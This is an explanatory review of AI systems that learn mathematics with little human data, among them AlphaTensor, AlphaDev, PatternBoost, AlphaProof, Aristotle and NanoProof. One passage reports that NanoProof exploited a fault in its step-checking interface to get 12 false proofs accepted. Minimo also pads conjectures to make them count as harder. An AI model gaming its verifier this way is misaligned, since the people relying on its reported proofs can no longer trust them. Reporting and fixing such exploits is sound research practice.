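Other provers practise on problems that people chose. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to use HOL4, a proof assistant like Lean. The agent's moves are tactics, commands such as "simplify" or "use induction on this variable", which often replace a goal with several easier ones. The agent keeps all its partial proofs and learns when to abandon one and return to another. Finished proofs are rare, so the agent also receives small rewards for partial progress.

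TacticZero learned without human proofs but still relied on human data. Wu and colleagues took 1,342 theorem statements from HOL4's library and used about 80 per cent of them for training. The agent could also use theorems that came earlier in the library. The part of the system that converts formulas into numbers had trained on 4,360 human-written definitions and theorems.

Wu and colleagues compared TacticZero with established automatic provers on the remaining 268 theorems, with ten seconds for each. With every library theorem to draw on, the provers E, Vampire and Z3 proved 68, 47 and 41 respectively. Together, and with a learned method for choosing relevant theorems, they proved 112. TacticZero did modestly better, proving 132, including 71 that the combined provers did not, but it missed 51 that they proved.

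Poesia and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for olympiad geometry, as highly effective and trained entirely on synthetic data. A solver designed for geometry produced this data, hundreds of millions of problems with solutions, by working out the consequences of given facts. AlphaGeometry needed no human solutions, but people supplied the axioms and the solver, and olympiad organisers chose the kind of problem it was built to solve. Its success therefore doesn't show what learning could have achieved without a specialised solver.

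| System | Source of practice problems | Other human-derived input |
|---|---|---|
| Ota and colleagues' agent | Its own searches | Axioms, inference rule, tests for choosing lemmas |
| Minimo | Its own conjectures and searches | Axioms, rules for well-formed statements |
| TacticZero | A human-written library | Tactics, library theorems, rewards for progress |
| AlphaGeometry | A geometry solver | Axioms, the solver |

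None of the four systems learned from human proofs. Minimo and the agent built by Ota and colleagues are closest to AlphaZero, because they also found their own problems.

### The drift towards artificial statements

Minimo's conjectures became harder, but mostly by becoming longer. An early one in group theory was $e = e$, where $e$ is the group's identity element, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then

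$$e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))).$$

Given the assumption, both sides equal $e$. The proof took nine steps, so Minimo had found a theorem that was hard by its own measure, but the result would not interest mathematicians.

Poesia and colleagues partly blame Minimo's fixed library. Minimo can't reuse its theorems as lemmas, so it has to prove everything from the axioms, and proofs can be exponentially longer without lemmas. Mathematicians build up definitions and results that let them state deep ideas briefly. Without such a library, padding a statement is the easiest way to make it harder.

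Conjecturers that start from human mathematics have similar problems. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP, 2025) is built from pretrained language models. Its conjecturer receives a known theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and proposes a related theorem. According to *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the proposed theorems are meant to be just beyond the prover's current ability. The prover attempts both these and the original training theorems, and learns from the proofs it finds. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to narrow to a few topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

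STP also uses "elegancy filters", which *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes as rules of thumb for discarding needlessly complicated conjectures. Such filters can remove obvious padding, but they may also remove useful statements that look odd. Ota and colleagues' agent produced one such lemma, which GPT-5 used in another successful proof. If $P$ stands for $A \to (B \to C)$ and $Q$ for $(A \to B) \to (A \to C)$, the lemma is $(P \to (Q \to D)) \to (P \to D)$. Ax2 already gives $Q$ whenever $P$ holds, so the lemma lets a proof drop the condition $Q$.

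### A theory of how a prover's knowledge grows

Chen and Li ask when a prover and a conjecturer can keep improving each other. They represent mathematics as a graph in which each point is a theorem. An edge joins two theorems only if every prover of the relevant type has nearly the same chance of proving one as the other. They also assume that the program can list a theorem's neighbours.

Training starts with some theorems whose proofs are already known, and then repeats a cycle:

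1. The prover trains on the current theorems until it can prove nearly all of them with a reasonable chance of success.
2. The conjecturer moves from each theorem to a random neighbour.
3. The prover attempts the new theorems. Because neighbours are about equally hard, it will usually find a proof within a manageable number of tries, and the checker confirms it.
4. The new theorems and proofs become the next training set.

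Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on how the graph is connected. For any finite set of theorems, count the edges that lead out of the set, and compare this with the set's total number of connections, adding up the neighbours of every theorem in it. If the conjecturer picks neighbours with equal probability, Chen and Li require the first number to be at least $1/\kappa$ of the second, for some fixed $\kappa$ and every finite set. Known theorems then always have many neighbours outside the set. After $t$ cycles, the number of theorems the prover can prove is, with high probability, at least

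$$C\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}.$$

$C$ is a constant that depends on the graph and the starting theorems, and $\epsilon$ is the largest share of the training theorems that the prover may fail to master. Growth is exponential if $\epsilon$ is less than $1/(2\kappa^2)$.

An infinite tree in which every theorem has four neighbours meets the condition with $\kappa = 2$. If the prover masters 95 per cent of each training set, the guaranteed number grows by about 18 per cent per cycle, or roughly fivefold in ten cycles. An infinite chain, in which each theorem has two neighbours, fails the condition because only two edges lead out of any stretch of mastered theorems, however long it is.

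The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about neighbours. It is easy to find positive whole numbers that satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, but much harder to prove that none satisfy $x^3 + y^3 = z^3$. These statements look alike but could not be neighbours in Chen and Li's graph. If important theorems are often much harder than anything near them, the graph may have too few edges for the guarantee to apply. The theory doesn't determine whether real mathematics meets this assumption.

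It also counts theorems without regard to their value. A prover could learn exponentially many slightly different sums and still know very little mathematics. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity. Pick a random theorem from the training set and take $\tau$ random steps through the graph. If $\mu_\tau(x)$ is the probability of ending at theorem $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the share of time that a very long walk spends there, the diversity is

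$$\frac{1}{\sum_x \mu_\tau(x)^2/\pi(x)}.$$

For example, suppose 100 theorems form ten equal clusters with few links between clusters. If the training set covers one cluster, a short walk will end at one of its ten theorems. Each of these has a probability of 0.1 and a long-run share of 0.01, so the diversity is 0.1. If the training set covers five clusters evenly, the diversity is 0.5. The maximum is 1, when the walk is spread over the whole graph in the same proportions as a very long walk.

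Chen and Li's improved conjecturer looks a few steps ahead and chooses neighbours that increase diversity, so it is more likely to leave a crowded cluster. On a special type of graph, with large clusters of $M$ theorems that each connect to $r$ others, they estimate that it explores up to about $M/r^2$ times faster than random steps. They haven't proved that random steps are as slow as this comparison assumes.

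Their conjecturer does not adapt to the prover's current strengths. It also always starts from a single theorem, so it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to propose "X implies Z", although combining results is a large part of mathematics. A set of theorems may be diverse yet uninteresting, so a prover still needs some way to recognise the valuable ones.

### Which theorems are useful, and who decides?

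One way to find useful lemmas is to learn from proofs people have written. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, note that large libraries of formal proofs contain millions of small intermediate results, of which people name and reuse only a tiny fraction. They estimated how useful the others were from how the proofs depended on one another. Automatic provers became significantly stronger when given the lemmas rated most useful. But the proofs came from a human-written library, so the estimates reflected which theorems people had wanted to prove.

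Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, suggest judging a theorem's usefulness without reference to people, by how much adding it to the known theorems shortens the description of everything that is provable. This standard rules out some artificial statements. For example, joining a hundred known theorems with "and" makes a long new theorem, but it takes about as much space to write down as the originals, so it saves nothing. However, nobody can list everything that is provable, so a program could only estimate the saving.

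*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* (Kasriel, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a more practical test to Minimo's training. Under this test, a theorem is useful if later proofs reuse it and if it makes other proofs more likely to succeed, both of which a program can measure. However, a theorem could do well by helping to prove artificial statements that the system invented.

Ota and colleagues use even simpler tests. They remove special cases, which cuts some redundant theorems, and choose theorems that are hard to prove again, which saves the agent from repeating difficult work. Neither test guarantees that a lemma will help prove anything else, but the improvement in the language models shows that the lemmas were useful to provers other than the one that found them. However, the problems came from Kleene's textbook, so the experiment measured usefulness for theorems that a person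 had selected.

According to Ota and colleagues, Kasriel and colleagues checked whether their theorems were useful beyond their own system by asking a language model. A language model is trained on a great deal of mathematics, so it may recognise a valuable theorem that simple measures would miss. But its answer depends on what people have written, and it could easily rate a statement like Lemma 2 as worthless. Measuring whether provers succeed more often with a lemma is a better test of whether it helps, though a language model's answer is better evidence of whether mathematicians would find it interesting.

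The choice of how to judge theorems also affects the pressure to model humans. A conjecturer rewarded when its theorems shorten later proofs gains nothing from knowing about people. If it were rewarded for high ratings from a language model trained on human text, it would do better by learning what earns those ratings, and some of that would be information about human taste. A judge used only for testing gives no rewards during training, but developers who kept whichever version it rated highest would still be selecting for high ratings.

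People can also write the standard themselves, or have a program search for one. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, a program from the 1970s, judged its conjectures by built-in principles and the evidence it collected. Poesia and colleagues credit it with arriving at the definition of prime numbers, though it didn't try to prove its conjectures. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) searched for rules that score how interesting a mathematical object is, using a language model to produce and refine candidates. They report that the best rules led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written ones. The rules are programs that can run without a human judge, but a model trained on human text helped to write them.

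### How far this is from superhuman mathematics

No prover in this group that finds its own problems is close to an expert human. Ota and colleagues' agent proved nine of 30 textbook exercises in the simplest branch of logic. The hardest human-written arithmetic theorem that Minimo proved was a level from a game for beginners. By contrast, systems that use language models trained on human mathematics reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

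AlphaGeometry is the strongest counterexample, since it solved olympiad problems without training on human solutions. But it worked only in geometry and relied on a solver built for that subject. Minimo's method applies to any domain with suitable axioms, but its results are much weaker.

The weakness may be partly due to scale. Minimo trained on only 1,000 conjectures per domain and Ota and colleagues' network was small, while AlphaZero used thousands of specialised chips. More computing power would probably help, but it would not give Minimo a growing library of theorems. Poesia and colleagues also expect a larger library to overwhelm Minimo's present method, which lists every possible step before choosing one. To scale up, Minimo would have to learn which theorems to consider at each point. Earlier provers learned this from human proofs or relied on hand-written rules.

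## Have systems without human examples made mathematical discoveries?

Provers that start from axioms struggle partly because the rules of mathematics don't determine which statements are worth proving. That difficulty disappears when a person sets one fixed problem and a short program can score every attempted answer. The problem might be to draw as many lines as possible between 20 points without forming a triangle. A computer can count the lines and check for triangles instantly, even if the best drawing is hard to find. On some such problems, programs that never saw a human solution have beaten the best results people had found.

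### Strassen's seven multiplications

The best-known case concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices computes each entry of the result from two products:

$$\begin{aligned}c_{11}&=a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21}, & c_{12}&=a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22},\\ c_{21}&=a_{21}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{21}, & c_{22}&=a_{21}b_{12}+a_{22}b_{22}.\end{aligned}$$

This takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out as follows:

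$$\begin{aligned}m_1&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}), & m_2&=(a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22},\\ m_3&=(a_{21}+a_{22})b_{11}, & m_4&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}),\\ m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_6&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\ m_7&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}).\end{aligned}$$

Additions and subtractions then give the result:

$$\begin{aligned}c_{11}&=m_5+m_4-m_2+m_6, & c_{12}&=m_1+m_2,\\ c_{21}&=m_3+m_6, & c_{22}&=m_5+m_7+m_1-m_3.\end{aligned}$$

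In $m_1+m_2$, for instance, the two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel and leave $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, as required.

Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can be matrices too. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes $7^2=49$ multiplications instead of the usual 64. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten applications take about 282 million multiplications instead of about 1.07 billion. Strassen's method needs more additions, but for large matrices the number of multiplications determines how fast the total work grows.

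### How AlphaTensor searches for faster methods

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for these algorithms into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, is a version of AlphaZero.

The game starts from a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2 by 2 matrices, the tensor is 4 by 4 by 4, with one dimension for the entries of each input matrix and one for the entries of the result. It contains a 1 wherever the product of two input entries is added into an entry of the result, and a 0 everywhere else. It has eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

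In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{w}$. Together they define a rank-one tensor $\mathbf{u}\otimes\mathbf{v}\otimes\mathbf{w}$, whose entry at position $(i,j,k)$ is $u_iv_jw_k$, and the program subtracts it from the array. A move corresponds to one multiplication. The list $\mathbf{u}$ specifies how to combine the entries of the first matrix, $\mathbf{v}$ does the same for the second, and $\mathbf{w}$ specifies where to add the product. If the entries are in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, Strassen's $m_1$ is the move

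$$\mathbf{u}=(1,0,0,0),\quad \mathbf{v}=(0,1,0,-1),\quad \mathbf{w}=(0,1,0,1).$$

This move removes the 1 for the product $a_{11}b_{12}$ in $c_{12}$, but it also makes three other positions non-zero, which later moves have to cancel. The usual method removes a single 1 with each move and takes eight moves. Strassen's method takes seven, although its first move increases the number of non-zero entries in the array.

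The player wins when only zeros remain. The moves then add up to the original tensor $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathcal{T}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{u}^{(r)}\otimes\mathbf{v}^{(r)}\otimes\mathbf{w}^{(r)}.$$

This equation proves that a method with $R$ multiplications works for every pair of matrices of that size. The player loses one point per move, so a higher score means a faster method. If the player runs out of moves, it receives a further penalty based on an upper bound on the number of moves needed to clear the rest.

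Most of the interesting versions of this game have more than a trillion possible moves, compared with hundreds in chess or Go, so AlphaTensor's tree search considers only a sample of moves that its network suggests. Fawzi and colleagues also gave it several kinds of help:

- They restricted the numbers in the lists to a small set, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. They acknowledge that this could rule out some efficient methods.
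- They supplied 5 million synthetic demonstrations. Breaking a tensor into a few rank-one terms is hard, but adding up random terms to make a tensor is easy, and the terms are then a known solution for that tensor. Training on both demonstrations and games worked much better than training on either alone.
- They rewrote each problem in many equivalent forms, typically 100,000, and let AlphaTensor play in all of them. It needed to succeed in only one.
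- They designed the network to suit the symmetries of tensors.

None of this is human data, because the demonstrations are solutions to random problems and include no person's method for multiplying matrices. But representing the problem as a tensor is a human idea that mathematicians have developed over decades.

### AlphaTensor's records and how long they lasted

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and improved on the best known methods for several sizes of matrix. For a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix, it reduced the multiplications from 80 to 76. For two 4 by 4 matrices, it found a method that uses 47, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in about 50 years. However, this method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. With ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 new ways to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications,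 but none with fewer. Fawzi and colleagues combined the methods it found to improve the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

AlphaTensor's results appeared in October 2022. By December, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) had presented other 47-multiplication methods for 4 by 4 matrices and a method for 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2 that uses 95 multiplications, fewer than AlphaTensor's record. Their program, which uses no neural network, takes a random walk among known methods. A step called a flip turns one method into another with the same number of multiplications, and a reduction produces one with fewer.

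The walk reached 95 when it started from AlphaTensor's own method, but got no lower than 97 from the usual method. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, added a step that helps the walk escape dead ends, and reached 94 from the usual method on a single processor thread. AlphaTensor trained on 64 TPU cores, with 1,600 more machines playing games. According to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$* (2026), flip-based searches have since improved the records for 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 matrices again.

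AlphaTensor beat the best human results without human examples. But its success on 5 by 5 matrices is weak evidence that the problem needed a learning system, because a random walk that people designed did better within about a year.

### Sorting with fewer instructions

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which applies AlphaZero's method to writing short computer programs. Each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic operation such as copying a number or comparing two numbers. AlphaDev runs the unfinished program on test inputs and receives a higher score for correct outputs and for a shorter or faster program.

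| Task | Best human program | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 18 instructions | 17 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

One of its savings is in a standard sorting routine, part of which computes the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. An earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs the smaller of A and B and can drop an instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues checked that no program in their setting can sort three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions.

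The researchers translated AlphaDev's routines into the programming language C++ and submitted them to a widely used standard library, whose maintainers adopted them after review. These were the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade. The new routines were up to 70 per cent faster on sequences of five numbers, but only about 1.7 per cent faster on sequences of more than 250,000.

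AlphaDev started from an empty program, without examples of human sorting routines. People chose the available instructions, wrote the tests and added rules to exclude pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a search that makes random changes to a program. The search couldn't match AlphaDev when it started from an empty program, but when it started from a nearly optimal human routine, it matched AlphaDev on all three tasks with a fixed number of inputs and used less computing power. A human example was therefore an adequate substitute for learning on those tasks. When the number of inputs could vary, AlphaDev's programs were faster than the search's, even when the search started from a human routine.

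### Counterexamples in graph theory

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. Many conjectures in graph theory are claims that every graph of some kind has a certain property, so a single exception refutes such a conjecture.

In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, Wagner (2021) trained a network to find counterexamples to conjectures. The network goes through the possible edges of a graph one at a time and gives a probability for including each. The program scores the finished graphs, keeps the best few per cent, and adjusts the network to make the choices behind them more likely. The score is the only feedback, and for a new problem, Wagner changes little except the scoring formula.

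His first example concerns connected graphs with $n$ points. The conjecture was that

$$\lambda_1+\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{n-1}+1.$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest number of edges that share no endpoints, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's table of connections, which tends to be higher when the graph has more edges. After a few hours on an ordinary computer, the network found a 19-point graph for which the left side is $\sqrt{10}+2$, or about 5.16, and the right side is about 5.24. Wagner then learned that a mathematician had already refuted the conjecture, though with a 600-point graph. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) reports that simpler search methods can refute it within seconds.

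Wagner also refuted several open conjectures, sometimes by finishing the work himself. In one case the network's best graph, with 30 points, was not quite a counterexample. Wagner noticed that all the high-scoring graphs had the same structure, a long path with a star near its middle. He enlarged this structure until it became a counterexample, at 203 points.

PatternBoost, by Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024), combines learning with a simple search that improves an object by small changes. Take the problem of 20 points and no triangles, for which the maximum is 100 edges:

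1. The search adds random edges to an empty graph until any further edge would make a triangle. In 40,000 attempts it typically reached about 66 edges. Its best result was 99, which it reached twice.
2. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trains on the best quarter of these graphs. It learns to produce similar graphs, just as a language model learns to produce text, but it never sees any text.
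3. The trained network proposes 100,000 new graphs, of which about 37,000 are usable.
4. The search removes any triangles from these and again adds edges. This time it reached 99 edges 47 times and 100 edges 46 times.

The best new graphs become the next training set, and the cycle repeats. Results on harder problems varied.

| Problem | Best by other methods | PatternBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest edges that keep a six-dimensional cube's diameter at 6 | 82 | 81 |
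| Most points in a 64 by 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 108 | 110 |
| Most edges between 40 points with no cycle of length four | 127 | 117 |
| Largest permanent of a 25 by 25 grid of 0s and 1s that avoids a given pattern | 5,200,384 | 5,101,230 |

The diameter in the first problem is the greatest number of steps needed to get from one corner to another. Mathematicians had conjectured that 82 edges was the minimum, and PatternBoost's graph with 81 was the first progress in 30 years. The permanent in the last problem counts the ways to choose 25 ones with no two in the same row or column. Charton and colleagues spent two weeks writing a specialised search for this problem, which did slightly better than PatternBoost.

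People supplied the scoring formula, the simple search and the way of writing each object as a string of symbols, which noticeably affected the results. For the 64 by 64 grid, they also trained PatternBoost on about a million arrangements from specialised searches that had run for about three months. A computer produced these arrangements, but the search methods contained human insight into the problem.

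### Programs for integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists more than 350,000 sequences, such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. In *Alien Coding*, Gauthier, Olšák and Urban (2023) trained a system to find a program that generates each one. It started with random programs in a language of 14 symbols. A checker compared each program's output with every sequence in the encyclopedia, so a program meant for one sequence could be found to generate another. A translation network then trained on the matches, learning to turn sequences into programs, and proposed new programs to check. After 190 rounds, the system had programs for more than 78,000 sequences.

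Gauthier and colleagues trained their system without human-written programs. But the sequences are human data, since mathematicians chose to record them, as they chose the theorems in TacticZero's library. The achievement is also hard to compare with human work. The encyclopedia already includes programs for about a third of its entries, and the checker confirms only the listed terms, so a program can match all of them and still produce wrong terms later. Some of the system's more than 20 definitions of the primes may define pseudoprimes, a slightly different set of numbers.

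Later work has built on these programs. *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch* (2025) applies a similar loop to proofs by induction on 16,179 problems from the encyclopedia, and proves 5,565 of them. Hand-written rules prove about 5,100, and the two approaches together prove 6,351. *Sequencelib* (2026) describes a project to translate programs for about 25,000 sequences into Lean, so that Lean can check statements about the sequences.

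### Systems that use language models

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, work on similar problems but have a language model write programs that construct or search for the answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and reports that it surpassed the best known results on important problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve, from 2025, keeps a population of programs. The language model modifies some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. Neither system counts as learning without human examples, because their language models had already trained on human text.

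AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 48 multiplications using complex numbers. It also reduced the multiplications needed to multiply a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix from 66 to 63. Dumas and colleagues note that an earlier announcement claimed a similar 4 by 4 result. They also found an equivalent method that uses only fractions and works in almost any arithmetic except modulo 2. AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication method works only modulo 2, so neither method replaces the other. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive $\langle$ 4x4x4:48 $\rangle$ algorithms into practice* (2026) keeps the 48 multiplications and reduces the other operations to 204.

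The work needed to multiply two very large $n$ by $n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$, and nobody knows the exact value of $\omega$. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Finding such bounds involves solving a difficult optimisation problem, which the researchers first reformulated so that they could handle a version with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. This and a better optimisation method lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model, then refined the method and raised the total improvement to about 0.000162. People and conventional optimisation had achieved about 60 per cent of that gain before AlphaEvolve contributed.

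Methods without language models remain competitive on matrix multiplication, as the flip-based records for 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 matrices show. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) extends the random walk to move between matrices of different sizes. The two approaches are harder to compare on other problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, but it also uses language models, as do the rivals it was tested against with equal computing budgets. A fairer test of what human text contributes would give a system like PatternBoost the same problems and budget.

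### Who chooses the problem and the score?

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and Wagner's network show that a system can be superhuman at a mathematical task without human examples. AlphaTensor's score depends only on the array and the number of moves, so knowledge of people would not have improved the score.

But people chose matrix multiplication because it matters, whereas Minimo, which had to choose its own statements, increasingly produced padded equations. A program can sometimes suggest the problem too. The conjecture in Wagner's first example came from AutoGraphiX, software that searches for relations between properties of graphs, but a person still decided that the conjecture was worth attacking.

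Choosing a score can also take a lot of work. For Charton and colleagues, subtracting two points per triangle often worked slightly better than rejecting every graph that contained one, because it gave credit to graphs that were nearly right. AlphaEvolve's users have to supply a written description of the problem, a first program and a way to score results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

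The score also has to be quick to compute, because these systems use it so often. On the permanent problem, Wagner's network worked well by itself only up to grids of about 10 by 10. Beyond that, calculating so many permanents took too long, even though the problem was still well defined. Charton and colleagues consider fast, reliable scoring crucial to PatternBoost and expect evaluation to be harder outside mathematics. For instance, a transit system's quality depends on how people use it over many years, which no short program can compute.

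## How much human material do the strongest mathematical systems use?

AlphaTensor and PatternBoost worked on one problem at a time, using a scoring program that a person had written for that problem. A system that can prove theorems in many branches of mathematics needs far more problems, and the strongest provers get theirs from people. These provers also learn from human proofs and ordinary text, although many of them use a version of AlphaZero's search and are often described as its successors.

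### AlphaProof, stage by stage

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced the best-known of these successors, AlphaProof, as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. Like AlphaZero's, its network suggests next moves, which here are tactics, and estimates how promising the current state is.

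*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a review of the field, gives the size of most stages of its training:

1. **Pretraining.** The network, which has 3 billion adjustable numbers, trained on 300 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. **Fine-tuning on formal proofs.** It then trained on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Each example paired a proof state with the tactic that came next.
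3. **Autoformalisation.** This is automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a proof assistant's language. A specially trained version of Gemini, Google's general language model, turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on it and became better at harder statements.
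5. **Practice for one problem.** If AlphaProof couldn't solve a target problem, it trained in the same way on variants of that problem.

The million problems ranged from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Gemini translated each problem in several ways, producing about 80 Lean statements per problem on average. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The reinforcement learning used only the statements, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself.

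The last stage works because solving an easier variant of a problem often gives part of the solution to the original. If a problem concerns all real numbers, for example, a variant might cover only whole numbers. When every attempt at the original has failed, the network can still learn from a proof of the variant.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists the computing used at each stage in TPU-days, each being a day's work by one of Google's TPU chips. Autoformalisation took 100,000 TPU-days, the main reinforcement learning took 80,000, and practice on variants took another 500 for each target problem. The paper gives only 10 for the initial training. That looks low, since a standard rule of thumb gives nearly 70 for a network and a text of this size, but either figure is far smaller than the others. The stages that imitated people therefore used by far the least computing. However,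 these figures leave out the computing used to create Gemini, which had itself learned from a huge amount of human text.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students that has six problems worth seven points each. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

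AlphaProof, like the original AlphaGo but unlike AlphaGo Zero, learned to imitate people before it practised on its own. It also needed a million human problems to practise on. In its announcement, DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaProof would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and to Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written mathematics.

### Aristotle

Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. Like AlphaProof, it builds on AlphaZero's search, but it relies more heavily on ordinary language (Harmonic Team, *Aristotle*, 2025).

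Aristotle starts from a pretrained language model, and the version that took the IMO had more than 200 billion parameters. It trained on a large collection of mathematical statements, most of which another program had translated into Lean. To prove a hard theorem, it first writes a proof in ordinary language and breaks this into short lemmas. It then translates the lemmas into Lean and searches for formal proofs. If some remain unproved, it revises the list and tries again. A separate solver handles geometry.

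Human solutions influenced this training in two ways. A language model can draft a proof in English only because it has read many such proofs. When a problem in the collection came with a human-written proof, Harmonic also used an automatic judge to remove from the training data any Lean proof that didn't follow it, even if the Lean proof was correct.

Aristotle also writes comments between the lines of its Lean code. Harmonic had to force it to do this early in training, but later the reward for successful proofs was enough to maintain the habit. Lean ignores comments, so the model probably kept writing them because they helped it find proofs. This is good evidence that ordinary language is useful to a prover that already knows it, but it doesn't show that a prover without any human language would need to invent something similar.

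Aristotle learned from people but could still find arguments that differed from theirs. One IMO problem concerned lines through points in a triangle. Human solutions typically rely on the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean. Aristotle instead found an algebraic proof involving rearrangements that leave no item in its original place.

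### Provers with published training data

Companies rarely release everything that went into a prover. NanoProof, which Kripner and Straka built to be reproducible, is a useful exception. It follows AlphaProof's design with a network a third of the size, and it doesn't start from anyone else's language model:

1. It trained on 10 billion tokens of web text about mathematics and code.
2. It trained on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib.
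3. It practised on 96,967 statements that earlier researchers had automatically translated into Lean. During this stage, a tenth of its training data still came from the human proofs.

NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of Olympiad and undergraduate problems, with 16 attempts at each. It used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

Kripner and Straka say they didn't begin with reinforcement learning because producing valid and varied tactics is difficult in itself. AlphaZero could choose a random legal move from a list, and every game it played had a result. A tactic is a piece of text, and random text is almost never valid Lean. Without some successful proofs, the network has nothing to learn from. Training on human text and proofs gets it to the point where some attempts succeed.

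Kripner and Straka also found that a prover can learn to exploit its verifier. An early version of the interface they used to check individual steps had a fault that let NanoProof pass 12 false proofs. Lean itself rejected the one they print in full. They corrected the fault and now check every finished proof separately in Lean. The prover could find the weakness without any knowledge of people because it was rewarded for whatever the interface accepted.

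Other recent provers use more human material. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a prover called Reaper-1 from a small pretrained model in Alibaba's Qwen series. They trained it further on formal and informal mathematics, steps from Mathlib proofs and about 25,000 problems from the competition website AoPS. Reaper-1 solved 79.9 per cent of the MiniF2F test problems. Pretraining may explain part of its lead over NanoProof, but Reaper-1 also had twice as many attempts, a much longer search and a separate network for finding relevant theorems.

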